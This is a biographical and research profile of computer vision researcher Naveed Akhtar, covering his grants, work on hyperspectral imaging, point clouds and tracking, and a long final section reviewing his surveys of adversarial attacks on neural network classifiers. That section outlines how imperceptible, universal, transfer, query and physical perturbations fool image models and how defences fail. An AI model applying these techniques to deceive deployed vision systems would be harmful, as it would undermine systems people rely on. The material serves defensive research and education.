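# Naveed Akhtar: career and research in computer vision

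## Who is Naveed Akhtar, and where has he worked?

Naveed Akhtar is a computer vision researcher at the University of Melbourne. Computer vision researchers build programs that extract information from images, video and 3D scans, and much of Akhtar's work concerns how far people can trust such programs. He spent most of his career before 2023 at the University of Western Australia (UWA) in Perth, where he completed his doctorate. He also worked with colleagues there to write the two surveys, from 2018 and 2021, that made him well known. Both review how small changes to an image can make a neural network misread it.

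A neural network classifier is a program that sorts images into categories. It puts the colour values of an image's pixels through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score for every label on a fixed list, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. Developers give the network many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it (its parameters) until the predictions mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the rules by hand.

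An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input, meant to make a model give a wrong output. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes the basic case, in which an attacker looks for the smallest noise pattern ρ that changes a classifier's label when added to a clean image I. The resulting image, I + ρ, is called an adversarial example. The noise is often too faint for a person to see, yet the network may assign high confidence to the wrong label. The first attacks needed a new perturbation for each image, but researchers later found universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a model on most images. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters and often computes the perturbation on another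 network, hoping that it will also fool the target.

### From household robots to hyperspectral images

Akhtar began in robotics. He took a bachelor's degree with honours at the National University of Sciences and Technology in Pakistan, then a master's in autonomous systems at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, a university of applied sciences near Bonn, according to the University of Melbourne's *Dr Naveed Akhtar*. The CSAuthors bibliography *Naveed Akhtar* lists four robotics papers from 2011 to 2014. The earliest is about robots that learn step by step through inductive logic programming, a technique that derives logical rules from examples. Two papers from 2013 deal with things that can go wrong around a service robot. One uses simulation to avoid "external faults", and the other classifies unexpected situations and reasons about them with "naive physics", the everyday understanding that, for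 example, an unsupported cup will fall. The 2014 paper is about making domestic robots carry out their tasks robustly. These methods are very different from the neural networks of his later research, but he does return to the question of how a machine copes with things its designers did not foresee.

By 2014 he was also publishing on hyperspectral image analysis, the subject of his PhD in computer science at UWA. His supervisors were Ajmal Mian, the principal supervisor, and Faisal Shafait, who spent part of those years as a postdoctoral researcher in Mian's group. Akhtar finished in 2016 with a thesis titled *Sparse representation for hyperspectral image analysis*. A hyperspectral image records dozens or hundreds of wavelength bands at each pixel, compared with three in a colour photograph. Sparse representation describes such data as a combination of a few elements from a larger set, called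 a dictionary.

Mian is involved in most of what follows. According to UWA's *Unveiling the power of AI*, he leads the university's Machine Intelligence Group and has an international reputation in 3D computer vision, AI and machine learning. Akhtar spent about a year as a research fellow at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, then rejoined Mian's group as a research fellow in mid-2017.

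He turned to a new subject, adversarial attacks, almost at once. The manuscript of the first survey was received in August 2017, so he and Mian must have started on the topic within weeks of his return, if not before. They had no dedicated funding for it, and the grant they acknowledge was one Mian held for modelling human actions in surveillance video. Dedicated funding came in 2019, when Mian began a three-year project on defences with the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government's main funder of university research outside medicine. The papers that the University of Western Australia (UWA) lists under that project include two that Akhtar wrote with other people in Perth: Jian Liu and Mohammad Jalwana, both doctoral students of Mian's, and the UWA professor Mohammed Bennamoun.

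### The intelligence fellowship, the lectureship and the move to Melbourne

In July 2021 Akhtar took up a fellowship from the Office of National Intelligence (ONI), which coordinates Australia's intelligence agencies. It seems to have been a grant he held at the University of Western Australia rather than a job inside ONI, although his title was research fellow "with" the office. The university records the fellowship as one of its own research projects, with Akhtar as the only investigator and a term of 19 July 2021 to 18 July 2023.

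He also became a senior lecturer in machine learning, AI and data science in UWA's Department of Computer Science and Software Engineering. The post combined teaching and research, and he supervised master's students, doctoral candidates and postdocs. He may have started in late 2021 or early 2022. The university's *UWA finalists announced in Premier's Science Awards*, from mid-2021, gives only his ONI title, while a biographical note at USERN, the Universal Scientific Education and Research Network, gives both titles and describes him as an area chair for a 2022 conference.

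The move to Melbourne is better documented, because a government grant moved with him. The grant was a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA, project number DE230101058), a three-year fellowship from the Australian Research Council. The council's public record of the grant, *Glass-box Deep Machine Perception for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that it was approved for UWA on 29 September 2022, with a term from 1 January 2023 to the end of 2025. Akhtar seems to have started later than planned. UWA's register gives the project's start date as 1 August 2023, two weeks after the ONI fellowship ended, which suggests that he delayed the DECRA until he had finished that fellowship. On 12 October 2023, the council changed the recipient from UWA to the University of Melbourne and reset the term to run from 9 October 2023 to 8 October 2026. So he changed universities in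 or very near the second week of October 2023 and took a full three years of funding with him.

At the University of Melbourne he is "Senior Research Fellow, DECRA" in the School of Computing and Information Systems. Unlike the lectureship he left, this is a research post named after a fixed-term grant. The university still gave him that title in early December 2026, two months after the term expired, so he may have an extension, or the page may be out of date. UWA still describes him as a senior lecturer and an ONI fellow, the titles he held before the move. A commercial listing, Academic Jobs' *Rate My Professor Naveed Akhtar*, has him as an adjunct senior lecturer at UWA. If that is right, he keeps an honorary tie to UWA, which gives the university a reason to keep his profile up.

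Melbourne credits him with 155 scholarly works. CSAuthors lists 160 or more, but its count includes at least two papers on aluminium alloys, from 2015 and 2017, by a metallurgist of the same name.

### Grants and collaborators

Akhtar has been an investigator on six main grants, all of which began between 2020 and 2023. Investigators appear here in the order UWA lists them.

| Project | Funder | Amount | Term | Investigators |
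|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTraP: Universal Transferable Perturbations for Machine Vision Disruption | US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | US$1,000,000 | 13 July 2020 to 13 January 2022 | Mubarak Shah, Ajmal Mian, Nazanin Rahnavard, Akhtar |
| DNA: Deceptive Neural-network Attack Signature Identification | DARPA | US$1,000,000 | 1 October 2020 to 31 March 2023 | Shah, Mian, Akhtar, Yogesh Rawat |
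| Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Trustworthy AI in Adversarial Settings | ONI | A$377,243 | 19 July 2021 to 18 July 2023 | Akhtar |
| Defending Artificial Intelligence against Deception Attacks | National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants, Australia | A$573,693 | 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025 | Mian, Akhtar, Richard Hartley |
| Enabling Glass-box Deep Machine Perception | Google | US$60,000 | 2023 to 2024 | Akhtar |
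| Glass-box Deep Machine Perception for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence | ARC (DECRA) | A$437,254 | 9 October 2023 to 8 October 2026 | Akhtar |

Most of the exact dates come from the University of Western Australia's project register, but the university's list of his grants dates the start of the deception-attacks project a year earlier, to 2022.

The two largest sums are the weakest evidence of Akhtar's own standing, because each million dollars was for a whole project with four investigators on two continents, not for his research alone. Both projects were funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. The first name on both is Mubarak Shah, who built up the computer vision centre at the University of Central Florida and has long experience in video analysis. Rahnavard, who came from signal processing, and Rawat, who works on video, are also at Central Florida. In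 Perth, Mian was the first investigator and Akhtar the second. The partnership gave Akhtar a place in a larger team. The first project was about making attacks, using perturbations that work on many images and carry over from one model to another. The second was closer to forensics and aimed to identify an attack from the signature it leaves.

Mian also led the national security grant, with Akhtar second and Richard Hartley third. Hartley, of ANU, is a mathematician by training and co-wrote the standard textbook on recovering 3D scenes from several photographs. He brought expertise in geometry to a team whose recent papers were mostly about neural networks. The project ran to the end of 2025, more than two years after Akhtar left Perth, and is one reason he continued to collaborate with Mian after the move.

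He held the other three grants alone. They total A$814,497 and US$60,000, and all three fund work on explaining what neural networks do, whereas the shared grants are about attack and defence. Two of the three have "glass-box" in their titles, which means a model whose reasoning people can follow, the opposite of a "black box". The DECRA is by far the most significant of the three, and the University of Western Australia's record of it, *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award*, lists it as a national-level honour.

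The Google funding came through the company's Research Scholar Program, which supports early-career professors working in fields relevant to Google, according to UT Austin's *Jon Tamir and Atlas Wang Receive Google Research Scholar Awards*. Google's *Research Scholar Program recipients* lists Akhtar, still at UWA, as one of three recipients in machine perception for 2023. Melbourne now lists the project among its research contracts, so this award apparently moved with him too.

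### Honours and editorial work

Akhtar won his first public prize as a student in 2015, when he and his supervisor were runners-up in the open category of the Extreme Imaging Competition. Canon's Australian research company ran the competition for university students who produce images as part of their research. The pair had increased the resolution of hyperspectral cameras on satellites by a factor of 32, according to Lab Online's *2015 Extreme Imaging Competition winners announced* (2015).

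In 2021 Akhtar was one of five finalists for the Woodside-sponsored Early Career Scientist of the Year award in the Western Australian government's Premier's Science Awards. The award is open to every field of science and goes to an outstanding scientist within five years of finishing their highest degree, according to the Government of Western Australia's *Premier's Science Awards*. Future Energy Exports CRC's *WA Early Career Scientist of the Year 2021* (2021) reported that the winner was Arman Siahvashi, a chemical engineer at UWA who works on liquid hydrogen. Akhtar also received an honourable mention that year for the Australian Pattern Recognition Society's early-career award, according to the University of Western Australia's *APRS Early Career Researcher Award*.

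UWA's register lists two more prizes for 2022. Academic Jobs identifies them as an early-career research award from UWA's School of Physics, Mathematics and Computing and a best-paper prize from the Image and Vision Computing New Zealand conference. His CSAuthors bibliography lists only one paper from that conference's proceedings, on a method for detecting COVID-19 in CT scans when training data are scarce and unbalanced, so the best-paper prize was presumably for that.

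In November 2023, a month after the move, he won the USERN Prize in formal science for research on "Enabling transparent and trustworthy Artificial Intelligence". The network gives five such prizes a year to young scientists, one for each broad area of research. USERN (2023) reported about 90,000 candidates, from whom its committee took 150 articles to the next round. The 90,000 were people who had been first author of a paper in a top-quarter journal in the previous year, so the figure may well include everyone who was eligible rather than only those who applied.

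His most recent honour is a 2025 best paper award from a workshop at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV), one of the field's leading meetings. According to ICCV's *Workshop on Safe and Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems*, the organisers wanted work on the failures of models that combine images with language, including hallucinations, leaks of private data and "jailbreaks" (inputs that bypass a model's safeguards). A workshop is a smaller event attached to the main conference, with its own reviewers, and its prize ranks below ICCV's own best paper award.

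Akhtar has also done a fair amount of reviewing and editing. Conferences count for as much as journals in computer vision, and their area chairs oversee the review of a batch of submissions and recommend which to accept. He was an area chair for the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) and the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2022, and for the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision in 2023. He has been an associate editor, the comparable role at a journal, for *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* and for *IEEE Access*, which published both surveys. He also guest-edited special issues of *Remote Sensing* and of *Neural Computing and Applications*; the second collected the best papers from a 2019 conference that Mian had chaired in Perth. According to USERN, CVPR and the journal *Pattern Recognition* have each named him an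 outstanding reviewer. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society of computer scientists, lists him as a Distinguished Speaker, whom universities and companies can invite to lecture.

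## What did he contribute to spectral imaging, 3D vision and tracking?

Akhtar's doctoral work was about the trade-off between spectral and spatial detail in cameras. A hyperspectral camera splits light into many narrow bands, so each band collects few photons, and the camera needs long exposures or large pixels to get a clean signal. Its images have rich spectra but little spatial detail. A finer sensor would make the signal worse because each pixel would collect even less light. An ordinary colour camera takes sharp pictures with little spectral detail. Hyperspectral super-resolution combines a coarse hyperspectral image with a sharp photograph of the same scene to estimate an image with both kinds of detail.

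### Rebuilding spectra from a photograph

The method that Akhtar, Shafait and Mian (2014), in *Sparse Spatio-spectral Representation for Hyperspectral Image Super-resolution*, presented at that year's European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) starts from the linear mixing model. This treats the spectrum of a pixel as a weighted sum of the spectra of the materials in it:

h ≈ Φα

Here h is a pixel of the hyperspectral image, with one number per band. Each column of the dictionary Φ is the spectrum of one material, and α holds the proportion of each material.

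The first step is to learn Φ from the coarse image. With all the coarse pixels as the columns of a matrix H, the algorithm looks for a dictionary Φ and coefficients A that

minimise ‖A‖₁ subject to ‖H − ΦA‖ ≤ η and Φ ≥ 0.

The term ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so that a few dictionary elements (atoms) explain each pixel. The spectra can't be negative because a surface can't reflect a negative amount of light. The team used 75 atoms, many more than there are materials in a typical scene, because scattering and fine mixtures can give one material several spectra. On a picture of coloured sponges, a dictionary of 50 atoms clearly separated the blue sponge from the green one, but a dictionary of 10 did not.

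The second step converts the dictionary to the photograph's colours. A matrix T describes how the colour camera sums the narrow bands into its three channels, so a pixel p of the photograph satisfies

p ≈ TΦβ.

The third step finds the coefficients β, and the last multiplies the original dictionary Φ by β to estimate the full spectrum, s ≈ Φβ.

In an invented example, a camera averages six spectral bands in pairs, so it records three values per pixel. Green paint has the spectrum (0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2), which the camera records as (0.1, 0.6, 0.2). Red brick has the spectrum (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8), which it records as (0.2, 0.2, 0.7). A pixel on the boundary between them is recorded as (0.125, 0.5, 0.325), which exactly matches a mix of three quarters paint and one quarter brick. Mixing the full spectra in the same proportions reconstructs all six bands for that pixel as (0.1,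 0.15, 0.425, 0.575, 0.3, 0.35).

With 75 atoms it is much harder, because three equations cannot fix 75 unknowns. Akhtar and his co-authors added two pieces of prior knowledge: proportions cannot be negative, and neighbouring pixels usually show the same materials. They therefore cut the photograph into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and made all 64 pixels of a patch P draw on the same small group of atoms:

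minimise the number of non-zero rows of B subject to ‖P − TΦB‖ ≤ ε and B ≥ 0.

Finding an exact solution takes too much computation, so they wrote a greedy algorithm, G-SOMP+. In each round it adds the 20 atoms that correlate best with the part of the patch still unexplained, then refits all the weights, keeping them non-negative. It stops when a round shrinks the unexplained part by less than 1%.

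### How good were the results?

The team tested the method on two public collections, CAVE (32 images of everyday objects) and Harvard (50 indoor and outdoor scenes). They simulated the coarse image by averaging blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, which reduced a CAVE scene from 512 × 512 pixels to 16 × 16. They simulated the photograph from the same original. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, Akhtar and colleagues reported errors of 0.6 to 3.8 on eight CAVE images, lower than every rival on every image. For a picture of a painting, the error was 1.3, against 4.3 for the next best method. On an aerial image of the Cuprite mines in Nevada, the error was 1.12, against 3.06 and 3.11 for two rivals.

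A later re-test did not reproduce these numbers. In *Hyperspectral Super-Resolution by Coupled Spectral Unmixing*, Lanaras, Baltsavias and Schindler (2015) ran the original code of five earlier methods: the 2014 method, a Bayesian one that Akhtar published the next year, HySure, and the methods of Wycoff and colleagues and of Yokoya and colleagues. The spectral angle in the table measures how much the shape of an estimated spectrum differs from the true one, regardless of brightness. Lower values are better in every column.

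| Method | CAVE error | CAVE spectral angle | Harvard error | Harvard spectral angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar, 2014 | 5.1 | 12.5° | 2.7 | 4.0° |
| Akhtar, 2015 (Bayesian) | 5.0 | 12.0° | 2.4 | 4.4° |
| HySure | 4.9 | 21.0° | 2.4 | 5.0° |
| Wycoff | 4.5 | 18.8° | 2.4 | 5.1° |
| Yokoya | 3.5 | 6.2° | 1.7 | 2.9° |
| Lanaras | 3.0 | 5.8° | 1.7 | 2.9° |

The 2014 paper had given its own average over CAVE as 2.29, less than half of the re-tested figure. According to Lanaras and colleagues, Akhtar's team told them that the quantity labelled "RMSE" (root mean square error) in both papers was actually the spectral norm of the error matrix. The spectral norm is never larger than the norm that RMSE uses, so the mistake made the results look better. The very high errors listed for Yokoya's method, such as 26.0 on the painting, were copied from someone else's paper and also appear to have been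 wrong, and that method actually beat both of Akhtar's.

Lanaras and his co-authors had a rival method to promote, but they used the original code, and the admission came from Akhtar's side. Akhtar's method was decent but not the best of its time. It preserved the shape of spectra better than HySure or Wycoff's method did, and unlike the three most accurate methods on CAVE, it didn't require exact knowledge of how the hyperspectral camera blurs the scene. The comparison between versions of his algorithm is probably still informative. The reported error was 4.97 with neither non-negative weights nor several atoms per round, 4.62 with non-negative weights alone, 4.10 with several atoms per round alone, and 2.29 with both.

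Akhtar also worked on unmixing to identify the materials in a pixel rather than to sharpen the picture. In *Futuristic greedy approach to sparse unmixing of hyperspectral data*, Akhtar, Shafait and Mian (2015) search a library of known spectra for the few that make up each pixel. Greedy algorithms suit this task, but many materials have very similar spectra, and an early wrong pick can make the result wrong. Their algorithm, OMP-Star, is designed to be more robust to this problem.

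### Letting the data choose the dictionary

The dictionary's size, 75 atoms, had to be set by hand, whereas the Bayesian methods infer it. Akhtar first applied this idea to super-resolution in *Bayesian sparse representation for hyperspectral image super resolution*, the 2015 method in the table above. The paper has 298 citations in Scopus, although the method's measured gain over the 2014 version was small. The method also dropped the non-negativity constraints, and Lanaras and colleagues found a few pixels with impossible negative intensities in most of its images.

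The fullest account of the approach is in a paper on recognition rather than spectra, *Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary Learning for Classification* (Akhtar, Shafait and Mian, 2015; published in a journal in 2016). In its model, each atom k has a probability πₖ of being used. For each training example i, a binary variable zᵢₖ, which equals 1 with probability πₖ and 0 otherwise, determines whether the atom is used, and a weight sᵢₖ determines how strongly. The atom's coefficient is the product zᵢₖsᵢₖ.

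Training begins with far more atoms than it needs, one and a half times the number of training examples. Gibbs sampling then redraws each unknown in turn, given the current values of all the others. If an atom is no longer used to represent the data, its probability falls to zero and is very unlikely to recover, so the algorithm can delete it safely. In the experiments, the dictionary reached its final size within about 10 of the 35 rounds.

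The method uses class labels to give each class c its own set of probabilities πₖᶜ, though all classes share one dictionary. An atom is removed only when no class uses it. An atom that is common in pictures of one person's face and rare in everyone else's helps to identify that person. To label a new image, the program expresses it as a combination of a few atoms and passes the coefficients to a linear classifier, which the team trained with the same probabilities.

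| Dataset | Task | Bayesian dictionary | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended YaleB | Faces | 97.19% | 96.32% |
| AR | Faces | 97.41% | 96.65% |
| Caltech-101, 30 training images per class | Objects | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Fifteen Scene Categories | Scenes | 98.67% | 97.01% |
| UCF Sports | Actions in video | 95.1% | 95.0% |

The lead is consistent but mostly small. On the two face datasets it is about as large as the variation between random splits of the data, or smaller. Speed is a better argument for the method. It took 1.2 milliseconds to classify a face on Extended YaleB, while the closest rival, which keeps every training image as an atom, took 53. The Bayesian method still required some hand-tuning, since the team set the priors and changed the assumed noise level for some datasets.

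Two direct sequels followed. Akhtar, Shafait and Mian (2016) returned to spectra in *Hierarchical Beta Process with Gaussian Process Prior for Hyperspectral Image Super Resolution* and added a Gaussian process, a standard way to build into a model the assumption that a curve should be smooth. Akhtar, Mian and Porikli (2017) learned the dictionary and the classifier together, instead of one after the other, in *Joint Discriminative Bayesian Dictionary and Classifier Learning*.

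Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced dictionaries for recognising faces and objects, and have largely taken over super-resolution too. An early example is *Unsupervised Sparse Dirichlet Net* (2018), which discusses Akhtar's Bayesian method as earlier work. Current research also tackles the harder problem of combining images from two cameras that do not line up. Akhtar's 2014 tests could not cover that case because both inputs came from one original image and matched perfectly. *Unaligned RGB Guided Hyperspectral Image Super-Resolution with Spatial-Spectral Concordance* (2025) and *Enhancing Unregistered Hyperspectral Image Super-Resolution via Unmixing-based Abundance Fusion Learning* (2026) both cite his early papers. Judging by the second title, newer methods still split pixels into materials and proportions.

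### A spherical kernel for point clouds

Akhtar's main work in 3D vision began with the question of how to apply convolution, the basic operation of most image networks, to point clouds. A convolution kernel is a small grid of weights that slides over the picture, with a separate weight for each position, such as above or to the left of the centre. The points in a point cloud don't lie on a grid, so such a kernel can't be applied to them directly. Developers can force the points into small cubes (voxels), but memory use grows with the cube of the resolution, and most voxels are empty. They can also train a small extra network to produce a weight for each pair of points, but this is slow.

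Lei, Akhtar and Mian (2019), in *Octree guided CNN with Spherical Kernels for 3D Point Clouds*, found a way to keep a fixed table of weights. Their kernel is a sphere around the target point, cut into bins by compass direction, elevation and distance. With 8 directions, 2 elevations and 3 distances there are 48 bins, plus one for the target point itself. Every bin has its own matrix of learned weights, and the output at point i is the average over its neighbours,

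zᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ Wₖ₍ⱼ₎aⱼ + b,

where Nᵢ is the number of neighbours, aⱼ is the feature vector of neighbour j, k(j) is the bin it falls in, and b is a constant. A nonlinear function follows, as in any neural network.

The bins must also treat a pair of points asymmetrically. The direction from point A to point B is exactly opposite to the direction from B to A. If both directions fell into the same bin, the network would apply the same weights both ways and lose fine geometric detail. The authors prove that this cannot happen if there are more than two compass divisions and no bin straddles the zero line of either angle.

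To find neighbours quickly, they used an octree, which divides space into eight cubes and keeps dividing each occupied cube into eight until it reaches single points or a fixed depth. The tree also determines the network's layers. Processing a cloud of 10,000 points took 34 milliseconds, while PointNet++, a leading network of the time, took about 115 milliseconds for roughly 1,000 points on the same machine.

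The network classified 92.0% of test objects correctly on ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects in 40 categories, compared with 90.7% for PointNet++ and 91.0% for the best listed rival. It scored 86.8% for labelling the parts of objects in ShapeNet, against 85.1% for PointNet++. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the total area they cover. On RueMonge2014, a scan of 700 metres of street façades, the network scored 63.6% by the same kind of measure, against 59.2% for the best earlier method. These were the best results among the methods compared, but the accuracy tables leave out PointCNN, a 2018 competitor that the paper discusses.

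*Spherical Kernel for Efficient Graph Convolution on 3D Point Clouds* (Lei, Akhtar and Mian, 2019), the preprint of the 2021 journal version, dropped the octree and went back to searching for all points within a given radius. The first paper had described such searches as needing too much computation for large clouds, but graphics processors can run them in parallel. The preprint also replaced each bin's weight matrix with single numbers, one per feature channel, and mixed the channels in a separate step, which cut the number of parameters. It reports a gain of 4.2% on RueMonge2014.

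They also compared spherical and cubic kernels on S3DIS, a set of indoor scans. A spherical kernel with 33 bins scored 61.0%, while cubic kernels scored 57.9% with 27 bins, 60.8% with 64 and 58.6% with 125. The 64-bin cube does well because it has an even number of cells per side, which preserves the asymmetry. An odd number leaves a central cell that contains opposite directions. The spherical kernel is therefore almost no more accurate than a well-chosen cubic one, but it needs only about half the parameters.

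Other designs have since replaced these kernels, including in Akhtar's own work. His bibliography, *Naveed Akhtar*, lists a "fuzzy" spherical kernel in 2020, a point cloud transformer in 2023 and, in 2024, a method for 3D meshes that uses continuous filters instead of discrete bins. *Efficient Point Cloud Processing with High-Dimensional Positional Encoding and Non-Local MLPs* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a journal paper with Akhtar as the last of seven authors, builds on multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers without convolution. It describes MLPs as the foundation of current point cloud processing but argues that complicated designs make it hard to see why they work.

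The paper divides such networks into two kinds of stage: abstraction, which summarises the point cloud, and refinement, which improves the resulting features. Early models concentrated on abstraction, while recent ones perform better because of elaborate refinement. The paper proposes replacing the slow MLPs that process relations among neighbouring points with non-local MLPs, which need less computation to update the features. A separate module encodes each point's position as a long vector, an idea borrowed from transformers. This encoding tells the network where a neighbour lies, which the spherical kernel had done with bins.

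### Tracking several objects at once

Akhtar's best-known tracking project, *Deep Affinity Network for Multiple Object Tracking* (2018), was another collaboration. Its first author, ShiJie Sun, was a doctoral student at Chang'an University in China who had been visiting UWA since October 2017. Mubarak Shah, the partner on the DARPA grants, was a co-author. A journal published the paper in 2021.

A tracker has to match each person or car in one video frame to the same one in the next, even when people cross paths, block each other from view or leave the picture. Usually, a detector draws a box around every object, and another program links the boxes over time. The Deep Affinity Network does the linking. It takes two frames with their detected objects, computes features for each object, and scores how likely each possible pair across the frames is to be the same object. It also allows for objects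 that have no match because they have just entered or left. The network learns the features and the scores together, so nobody has to design a similarity measure by hand.

The weakness of this arrangement is that it cannot match an object the detector misses. Akhtar's later papers moved towards detecting and tracking objects in one model, first with a system presented at ECCV in 2020 and then with one for traffic scenes in 2024. His newest tracking work uses a written description to specify the object to follow. A 2025 conference paper covers this task, called 3D "visual language tracking", in ordinary single-camera video. The University of Melbourne already lists a journal article, dated 2027, with a new benchmark and model for the task.

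## What did his work on adversarial attacks establish?

In two surveys, Akhtar argues that adversarial attacks are a practical danger to computer vision, and the second survey is more pessimistic than the first. His experiments are narrower in scope. He and his colleagues built an early defence that worked well against the kind of attack it was trained on but poorly against another kind. He also helped to use attacks to visualise what a network has learned, and to show that an altered image often contains traces of the method used to alter it.

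### The 2018 survey

Akhtar and Mian called their article the first comprehensive survey of adversarial attacks on deep learning in computer vision. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had discovered in 2013 that deep networks were vulnerable to these attacks, and most of the papers in the survey were less than two years old.

The survey starts with Szegedy's version of the problem. Given a clean image I and a wrong label ℓ, the attacker wants the perturbation ρ that solves

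minimise ‖ρ‖₂ subject to C(I + ρ) = ℓ and I + ρ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

C is the classifier, and ‖ρ‖₂ measures the size of the change across all m pixel values. The last condition keeps each value within the range a real image can have. An exact solution is hard to find for a deep network, so attackers use an approximation.

A universal perturbation has to work on most images, so the condition is different:

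P(C(I) ≠ C(I + ρ)) ≥ δ subject to ‖ρ‖ ≤ ξ.

Here P is the probability over randomly drawn images, δ is the share of images on which the attacker wants to fool the classifier, and ξ is a limit on the perturbation's size. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced these perturbations, fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images with a perturbation about 4% as large as the image. An attacker can compute such a perturbation in advance and add it to any image immediately.

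The survey defines black-box attacks loosely. The attacker may know the network's architecture or how its developers trained it, but not its parameters. Under the stricter definition in the 2021 sequel, a black-box attacker sees at most the model's predictions, and anyone with partial inside knowledge counts as a white-box attacker with restricted knowledge.

Akhtar and Mian review attacks on classifiers roughly by date and compare twelve in a table that rates each attack's strength. The ratings are based on their impression of the literature rather than a common test. They then cover attacks on systems that do other tasks, such as answering questions about pictures or playing games. One attack could make pedestrians disappear from a network's labelled map of a street scene while leaving most of the map unchanged.

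The survey has a separate chapter on more realistic tests of adversarial examples. Most experimenters at the time fed altered files straight into a network, so some researchers thought the examples were only a curiosity. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures and viewed them through a phone camera, and a classifier still misread many of them. Another team used posters and stickers to fool a road-sign classifier from several distances and angles. Anish Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle from many viewpoints. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google when they could see only the labels returned. The three classifiers mislabelled 84%, 96% and 89% of the altered images.

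Akhtar and Mian report that the road-sign attack failed against two standard object detectors, YOLO 9000 and Faster R-CNN. But they give more weight to the turtle and conclude that the threat is real in the physical world. The tests show that an attack can still work after it is printed and seen through a camera from different viewpoints. They are weaker evidence of how often anyone would try it, because all of them were demonstrations by researchers.

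Akhtar and Mian found that researchers did not agree on why networks have this weakness. The best-known explanation, from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, is that modern networks behave too much like linear functions. If a score is a weighted sum w·I of an image's pixel values, a perturbation ρ adds w·ρ to it, with one small term for each value. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large one if they all push the score in the same direction. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin called this explanation "unconvincing" and constructed image classes on which linear classifiers don't have the problem. In their view, the weakness arises when the boundary between classes lies too close to the data. Akhtar and Mian held that linearity makes networks more vulnerable but is probably not the only cause.

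They sort defences by what the defender changes: the training or the input, the network itself, or an external module added to it. Some defences try to recover the right label, while others only detect that an input is adversarial. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, performed best. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had used it to reach 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits. They reached only 45% on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, even though the perturbations there were much smaller. Other researchers had proved guarantees for their defences, but those methods needed too much computation for large networks.

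Many other defences had already failed. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner alone had beaten defensive distillation, a popular training method, and ten more defences. Akhtar and Mian therefore wanted anyone proposing a new defence to estimate how well it would withstand obvious countermeasures. They still expected that so much research would eventually make deep learning robust enough for safety-critical uses.

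### What had changed by 2021

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), which Akhtar wrote with Mian, Mubarak Shah and Shah's colleague Navid Kardan, covered work published since 2018. More than 3,000 papers had appeared since the first survey, so the four concentrated on peer-reviewed work. They found over 400 papers from the previous three years at six leading venues. About 74% of those at machine learning venues were mainly about defence, compared with 40% at computer vision venues.

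Most attacks still relied on the gradient, which measures how a model's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. The biggest shift was towards black-box attacks. One of the two main kinds, the transfer attack, uses a perturbation made on another network. On ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs, researchers considered a 40–50% fall in accuracy a good result if no pixel value changed by more than 15 on a scale of 255. Success depended on how similar the networks were. A perturbation made on one Inception network cut accuracy by about 50% on a newer version of Inception, but by only about 25% on ResNet-50, which has a different design.

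In a query attack, the attacker sends many altered images to the target model and learns from its outputs. Such attacks took from 20,000 to more than 100,000 queries for one ImageNet image, and about 1,000 for a 32 × 32 pixel image. An online service could well notice so many near-identical requests.

Akhtar and colleagues also criticised how the field tested transfer attacks. Researchers usually computed the perturbation on a network trained on the same images as the target network. A real attacker often would not know the training data, so the published success rates may overstate the danger to a private system.

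Defences had not fared much better than before. Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen whose designers had tried to account for attackers who adapt to the defence. Akhtar and his co-authors saw the most promise in adversarial training and in certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. But networks made to withstand stronger attacks are less accurate on clean images, and most certificates hold for only one way of measuring a perturbation's size. The 2018 survey had described a study in which more accurate networks were generally also more robust. The two findings are compatible because that study compared ordinary networks, while the later trade-off applies to networks deliberately made robust.

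Akhtar treats attacks as a practical danger in both surveys, but he became less optimistic about a solution. By 2021 he and his co-authors expected the problem to last as long as deep learning does. They described the arms race as promising for researchers in the field, "but not so much for deep learning in practice". The evidence for this judgement is strongest for digital attacks, where the attacker can alter the file itself. They acknowledged that physical attacks had received less research and usually involve a conspicuous shape or texture, because a camera only records what is visible.

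Akhtar and his co-authors also expected attacks to spread to models that combine images with language. In a 2025 paper, he studied how such models are affected by perturbations to an image's frequencies (its coarse and fine patterns) rather than to individual pixels.

### A defence that depended on secrecy

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017) also described what they called the first dedicated defence against universal perturbations in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, which they presented at CVPR in 2018. Its two parts sit in front of the classifier, so the owner of a working system doesn't have to change the classifier.

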